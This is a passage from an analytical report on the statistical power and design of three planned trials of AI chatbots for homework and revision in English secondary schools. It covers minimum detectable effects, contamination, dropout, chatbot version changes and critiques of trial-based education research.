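If Verian's maths trial recruits all 51 schools, gives Guided Learning to half of them and tests 50 pupils in every school, its MDES would be about 0.23 standard deviations (SD), or three months of progress by the EEF's table. This estimate also assumes that 15% of the variance lies between schools and that earlier scores explain half of all variance. P(1 − P)J is then 0.25 × 51, or 12.75. The schools' part of the formula is 0.15 × 0.5 ÷ 12.75, or 0.0059, and the pupils' part is 0.85 × 0.5 ÷ (12.75 × 50), or 0.0007. The square root of their sum is 0.081, which is multiplied by 2.86 to give the MDES.

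Nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between schools, so testing more pupils in each would barely reduce it. With 200 pupils per school instead of 50, the minimum detectable effect size (MDES) would fall only to 0.22.

Assigning pupils within each school would lower the MDES considerably, to about 0.07 SD on the same assumed values. Each school would have pupils in both groups, so a strong maths department would raise both averages, and the formula would lose its term for differences between schools. This figure assumes that Guided Learning has the same effect in every school. If the effect varied between schools with a standard deviation of 0.2, the MDES would be about 0.11 SD.

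The same assumptions give these illustrative figures for all three trials:

| Trial | Maximum schools | MDES if whole schools are assigned | MDES if pupils are assigned within schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths homework | 51 | 0.23 SD | 0.07 SD |
| Science revision (any two of the three groups) | 63 | 0.26 SD | 0.08 SD |
| Biology | 20 | 0.38 SD | 0.12 SD |

The biology team is probably planning to assign pupils or classes within schools, because a trial that assigned 20 whole schools could detect only a very large effect.

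The real figures could be better or worse. In *Using Covariates to Improve Precision*, Bloom, Richburg-Hayes and Black (2005) found from American school districts' test scores that adjusting for pupils' earlier scores cut the number of schools a trial needed to about a fifth in middle schools and a tenth in high schools. If the middle-school figure applied, Verian's trial of 51 schools could detect an effect of about 0.15 SD. But English pupils in Year 9 last sat national tests three years earlier, and those tests did not cover science. Scores on a short test of one topic may also be harder to predict than scores on a general exam.

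Differences between classes, by contrast, would make the MDES somewhat larger. Many English schools group pupils for maths by attainment, and *Power Analysis in R* sets out a fuller formula that adds a term for classes. Singh, Uwimpuhwe and colleagues have estimated several of these values from English national data, including for pupils eligible for free school meals, so the teams do not have to guess them all.

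### What a finding of "no effect" would mean

An effect of 0.23 SD would be unusually large for a trial of this kind. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) covers 141 large trials with 1.2 million pupils, 82 from the EEF and the rest from a US government body. The average effect was 0.06 SD, about one month of progress. The smallest effect a trial could reliably detect (its MDES) averaged 0.21 SD overall and 0.24 SD for the EEF's trials, so most of the trials were designed to detect effects several times larger than the typical one.

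Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also compared how well each trial's data fitted two possibilities, no effect and a fairly small benefit. In 40% of the trials, neither possibility fitted at least three times as well as the other, so those trials did not settle whether there was a fairly small benefit or none. A clear result is harder to get from the AI trials, because they need to detect harm as well as benefit.

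If the true effect of Guided Learning were 0.06 SD, a trial on the assumed values would have about an 11% chance of detecting it if it assigned whole schools, and about a 64% chance if it assigned individual pupils. If a trial that assigned schools found a difference of exactly zero, the plausible range for the true effect would run from a loss of 0.16 SD to a gain of 0.16 SD, or two months of progress in either direction. A newspaper could then report that AI homework help "makes no difference", even though the trial had not ruled out a difference that most headteachers would care about. If a trial that assigned pupils found the same result, the range would be only about 0.05 SD either way, which would be good evidence that six weeks of Guided Learning does little on average.

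Under the system in EEF (2019), each finding received a security rating of 0 to 5 padlocks, regardless of whether the programme had worked. The rating alone therefore cannot show whether a programme had an effect. Even a well-run trial can produce a range of plausible effects too wide to distinguish no effect from a modest one.

However, there is good reason to expect effects larger than 0.06 SD, because the EEF asked for tests close to what pupils had used the AI for, whereas its past trials often used broad exams. In *Experimental education research*, Sims, Anders and colleagues cite a review in which the median effect was 0.17 SD on narrow tests and 0.10 SD on broad ones. They also describe an American trial in which 54 maths classes practised either one type of problem at a time or a mixture. A month later, pupils who had practised the mixture were 0.83 SD ahead on a surprise test of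 exactly the material in the worksheets.

An effect that large would be obvious in any of the three AI trials. But Sims and colleagues warn against comparing the size of such an effect with effects on other tests.

### Disadvantaged pupils

Results for disadvantaged pupils will be less certain, because there are fewer of them. If 12 of the 50 pupils tested in each school were disadvantaged, the illustrative MDES for them in the maths trial would be 0.27 SD with whole schools assigned and 0.15 SD with individual pupils assigned.

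The EEF also needs to know whether AI affects disadvantaged pupils differently from their classmates. The choice of design matters less for this question, because a school's strengths and weaknesses tend to affect both groups and so largely cancel out when researchers compare the gap between the groups. On the same assumptions, either design could detect a difference in effects of about 0.17 SD.

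That is still too coarse to detect a change the EEF would care about. Suppose Guided Learning raised other pupils' scores by 0.06 SD and lowered disadvantaged pupils' scores by 0.06 SD. The gap would widen by 0.12 SD, or two months by the EEF's table, while the average for all pupils would rise by only 0.03 SD. The trial would probably find no significant effect overall and no significant difference between the groups, but those results would not show that the tool was fair.

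The teams could improve their chances of detecting effects on disadvantaged pupils by recruiting schools with more of them. If half the pupils tested were disadvantaged and pupils were assigned individually, the smallest detectable effect for disadvantaged pupils would fall from 0.15 to 0.10 SD, and the smallest detectable difference between their effect and other pupils' would fall from 0.17 to 0.14 SD. The teams could also measure disadvantage in the same way, to make it easier to look for a consistent pattern across the three trials.

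### Comparison pupils who use AI

Random assignment decides which pupils get a chatbot from the researchers, but comparison pupils can still use one at home. Suppose a chatbot lowers scores by 0.20 SD, and every pupil in the AI group uses it, as do 40% of the comparison group. The measured loss will be only 0.12 SD, because the comparison group's average score also falls, by 0.08 SD.

If the researchers know who used AI, they can correct for this by dividing the measured loss by the difference in use between the groups (0.12 ÷ 0.6 = 0.20). They could collect the information with short weekly diaries, like the ones teachers will complete in the Education Endowment Foundation's Copilot trial. Pupils may not admit to using AI for homework, though, so anonymous answers would help. The correction works only if both groups use the same kind of AI. In the maths trial, one group will have guided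 Gemini while comparison pupils may use ordinary ChatGPT, so dividing would not separate the two tools' effects.

If the revision session in the science trial takes place in school, supervision solves much of the problem during the session, but not in the gap before the test.

Assigning pupils within a school creates another risk, because friends in different groups may share the tool. Bloom and colleagues recommend assigning whole schools when a new method is likely to spread between classrooms, but say little is known about when this happens. Under the values assumed for the maths trial, assigning whole schools would be the more sensitive design only if sharing removed more than about two-thirds of the effect. Unless the researchers expect sharing to remove that much, they would usually do better to assign pupils or classes and measure how much sharing occurs.

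### Pupils who ignore the tool or leave guided mode

Some pupils in the AI group will not use the AI. The EEF's *Evaluation glossary* describes intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers compare the groups as originally assigned, including pupils who never opened the tool. If 30% of pupils use Guided Learning and gain 0.20 SD, and the rest gain nothing, the group's average gain will be 0.06 SD.

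Keen users probably work harder anyway, so comparing them with everyone else, as a company might prefer to do, could exaggerate the tool's effect. A better method is to divide the average gain across all pupils offered the tool by the share who used it (0.06 ÷ 0.3 = 0.20). This keeps the benefit of random assignment as long as access did not affect pupils who never used the tool. Schools need both numbers. They can expect an average gain of 0.06 if they offer the tool and their pupils respond in the same way, while the 0.20 indicates what they might gain by persuading more pupils to use it.

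If pupils switched from guided to standard mode, the two modes would look more alike than they are. Researchers can lock school accounts to one mode and use the chatbot's records to check what pupils received.

### Recruitment and dropout

The EEF's *Recruitment and Retention Guidance* (2026) lists three past projects that contacted about 10 to 24 schools or other settings for each one that signed up. At those rates, the three AI trials would need to contact roughly 1,300 to 3,200 schools to fill all 134 places. Projects that start in September typically recruit from January to June. The AI trials opened recruitment at the end of November for work that begins in spring, so any that start early in the year will have much less time to recruit.

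Recruiting fewer schools than planned would make the trials less able to detect small effects. If Verian recruited 40 schools instead of 51 and assigned whole schools to groups, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect (the MDES) would rise from 0.23 to 0.26 standard deviations in our illustrative calculation. Free participation and interest in AI may make recruitment easier than usual, but volunteer schools may also be unusually enthusiastic about AI. Publishing how they differ from other schools in results and intake would help headteachers judge whether the findings apply to their own schools.

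Dropout after assignment is more serious because it can bias the result. If five of 25 comparison schools leave before the test, and their pupils average 0.3 SD below those in the other 20, the comparison group's average will rise by 0.06 SD without anyone learning more. That is enough to hide a benefit of the size that large trials typically find.

According to the guidance, some schools were reluctant to join past trials because they might end up in the control group. The researchers could offer control schools the AI materials after the trial and pay them for completing the tests. They should also test pupils in schools that stop using the AI, because even a school that gives up on Gemini after two weeks can provide useful evidence about it.

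### Novelty

Pupils may work harder because they have something new or know that researchers are studying them. The EEF suggests giving the comparison group a different activity instead of leaving it to carry on as usual. The science trial does this in effect, because its guided and standard groups both get a chatbot, so novelty should hardly affect the difference between them. It could still affect the comparison between either group and pupils who revise without AI.

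The maths trial has no such protection. Verian could check whether pupils' use of Gemini falls over the six weeks, as teachers' use of AI did in the EEF's earlier trials. If use fell sharply, the average over the trial might overstate what a school would get from a full year.

### Changes to the chatbots

If Google or Microsoft updated its chatbot in May, a school that took part in March would have tested a different version from one that took part in June. Running all the groups over the same weeks would keep the comparison fair, because an update would reach them at the same time, but the result would average the effects of two versions.

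The researchers could ask the companies to keep one version available until the trial ends. That would keep the treatment consistent, but it might no longer match what other schools were using. An easier precaution is to record the version and save pupils' conversations, with suitable privacy protection. When a new version appears, researchers could submit the same pupil messages to it and see whether it gives away more answers or asks better questions. This would indicate how far the old result is likely to apply, though not how much pupils learn from the new version.

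### Will the results be out of date?

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) published the results of its ChatGPT trial about five months after teachers finished, and those of its Aila trial about ten months after. At that pace, results from a trial that ended in July 2027 would appear between December 2027 and May 2028. The EEF has asked the teams to report rapidly, but some of the chatbots will probably still have changed by then.

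The usual reply is that cognitive offloading will outlast any particular product. Similarly, Barnard, Fesler and Loeb argue in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* that schools cannot rely only on studies of individual products, so they should ask whether a tool gives pupils more of the experiences that research has linked to learning, such as solving complex problems and discussing ideas in depth.

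This reply is right about the direction of an effect but much less reliable about its size. A pupil who copies an answer skips the practice, whether the answer comes from GPT-4 or a later model. In the Chinese homework study, the loss in exam scores persisted as chatbots changed, but it shrank by about a third between early 2023 and June 2025.

Sims and colleagues distinguish trials that test a theory from those that inform a decision. A theory in education usually predicts only which group will do better, while a school choosing between products needs to know by how much. Of the two guided-AI trials, the science trial is more likely to produce a lasting result, because it tests whether guidance helps. The maths trial is closer to an evaluation of one product, so its result will lose value faster. A future version of Gemini that monitored pupils' work and started conversations itself might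 have quite different effects from one that only responds to questions.

### Can a few weeks tell us about years?

The three trials mostly cannot show how using AI affects pupils' learning over several years. A pupil who uses AI for six weeks may keep study habits that would disappear after three years, or may copy at first and later learn to use the tool better. Barnard and colleagues note that gains from educational programmes often fade.

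Multiplying a short-term effect by the number of months does not reliably estimate the long-term effect. In Eedi's own account of its homework trial, a gain of 0.17 SD took a year to appear, grew to 0.46 SD after 18 months, then fell to about 0.3 SD after 24. Even allowing for the company's interest in reporting good results, no simple rule would have predicted the later figures from the earlier ones.

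The short trials are still useful. If pupils learn less about a science topic when they revise it with standard AI, schools have a reason to be careful about using it for that topic now, whatever happens over three years. A clear short-term loss would also make it harder to argue that schools should expand AI use while they wait for long-term evidence. A short-term gain would offer only limited reassurance, because dependence on AI might build up slowly.

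### Are trials asking the wrong question?

The education academic Sandra Leaton Gray (2026) raises a broader objection in *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession*, arguing that England has spent 15 years building a system for evaluating educational programmes and may have become "very good at answering the wrong questions". Leaton Gray argues that the choice of what to measure is never neutral, and that focusing on selected outcomes can push aside questions about childhood, relationships and inequality. Leaton Gray also put the concern to MPs on the Education Committee in October. Leaton Gray thinks AI is becoming part of the infrastructure of childhood, so the important question is what happens to children's development when they no longer need to do a task themselves.

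Leaton Gray wrote this a month before the EEF announced the three trials, and the main target was the government's EdTech Testbed, which evaluates products. The criticism applies less to the EEF's trials, because they set out to study what happens when pupils hand over a task to AI. But they will cover only a small part of that. A biology test after three weeks doesn't measure a teenager's confidence in their own ideas or whether they still ask a teacher or friend for help.

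Leaton Gray also argues that more evidence about programmes has not solved the problems it was meant to address, including the gap between disadvantaged pupils and others. This is a fair reason not to expect trials to close the gap, especially when their average effect is 0.06 SD, but a weaker reason not to run them, because the gap also depends on poverty, attendance and whether schools act on the results. Without trials, schools would have to rely more on companies' claims, and Lucas reported that reviewers in the government's recent pilot could not substantiate most of those.

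The criticism is more convincing about money and influence. Leaton Gray describes the EEF as England's biggest funder of educational research, so its preference for trials affects what academics choose to study. The best response is to fund other kinds of research as well. Trials are still needed because interviews with pupils could not establish whether guided AI improves their science scores, but they cannot establish what kind of childhood people want.

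### What other research could add

The Nuffield Foundation's project on AI in schools covers some of what the trials leave out. Rosemary Luckin of Educate Ventures Research and Justin Spooner of Unthinkable are studying wellbeing and equity as well as learning. They plan to compare seven schools in depth and survey more than 70 people who lead on AI in schools. They also plan to develop a framework that schools can use to collect their own evidence, then try it in three or four schools.

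The seven-school project could reveal effects that the trial teams did not think to measure, such as teachers setting different homework because they expect pupils to use AI. It will be poor at establishing causes, because seven schools are too few to separate the effect of AI from other differences between them, and all belong to a network of schools already exploring the technology. The project will be most useful if it produces specific ideas that later trials can test.

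The EEF's Core Components Project, introduced in October 2026, takes a different approach, in which researchers have divided educational programmes into 78 components, such as representing a concept visually or giving pupils information about their performance during a task. They have labelled more than 180 programmes with the components each contains. A teacher who comments on pupils' writing as they work would share a label with a maths program that marks each answer immediately, although the two seem to have little in common.

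Guided AI could fit into this scheme, because it combines questions, hints and feedback. If programmes with immediate feedback tended to have larger effects, that would be a reason to expect the same of an untested chatbot. But programmes with good feedback may also have better training or more motivated teachers. With 78 components, just over 180 programmes and imprecise results from each, many apparent patterns will be due to chance. The EEF acknowledges that the labels alone are not enough to identify effective components. A trial that gave two groups the same chatbot, one with hints and one without, would test the effect of hints much more directly.

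Such trials need not be expensive. Sims and colleagues estimate that an experiment on teaching students to explain mathematical proofs to themselves cost its funder about £27,000, compared with around £500,000 for an average EEF trial. Researchers could run a similarly small experiment on hints and repeat it when a new model came out. This could quickly show whether an earlier finding still held, though it would not predict the effect on a whole school.

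To study longer periods, researchers could compare schools that have already made different choices. The EEF's *Student Grouping Study* matches schools that teach mixed-attainment maths classes with similar schools that group pupils by attainment. A similar study could follow schools that use chatbots for homework and schools that do not. Sims and colleagues report that when researchers had good records of pupils' earlier scores, such comparisons have come close to the results of randomised trials, with a typical error of 0.01 to 0.03 SD.

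Those small errors apply to differences between schools, not to individual pupils' choices. Researchers could use the method to study the effect of a school's AI policy over several years, but would find it much harder to study pupils who choose to use ChatGPT at home. Those pupils may differ from their classmates in motivation, confidence or help from parents, which their earlier test scores don't measure.
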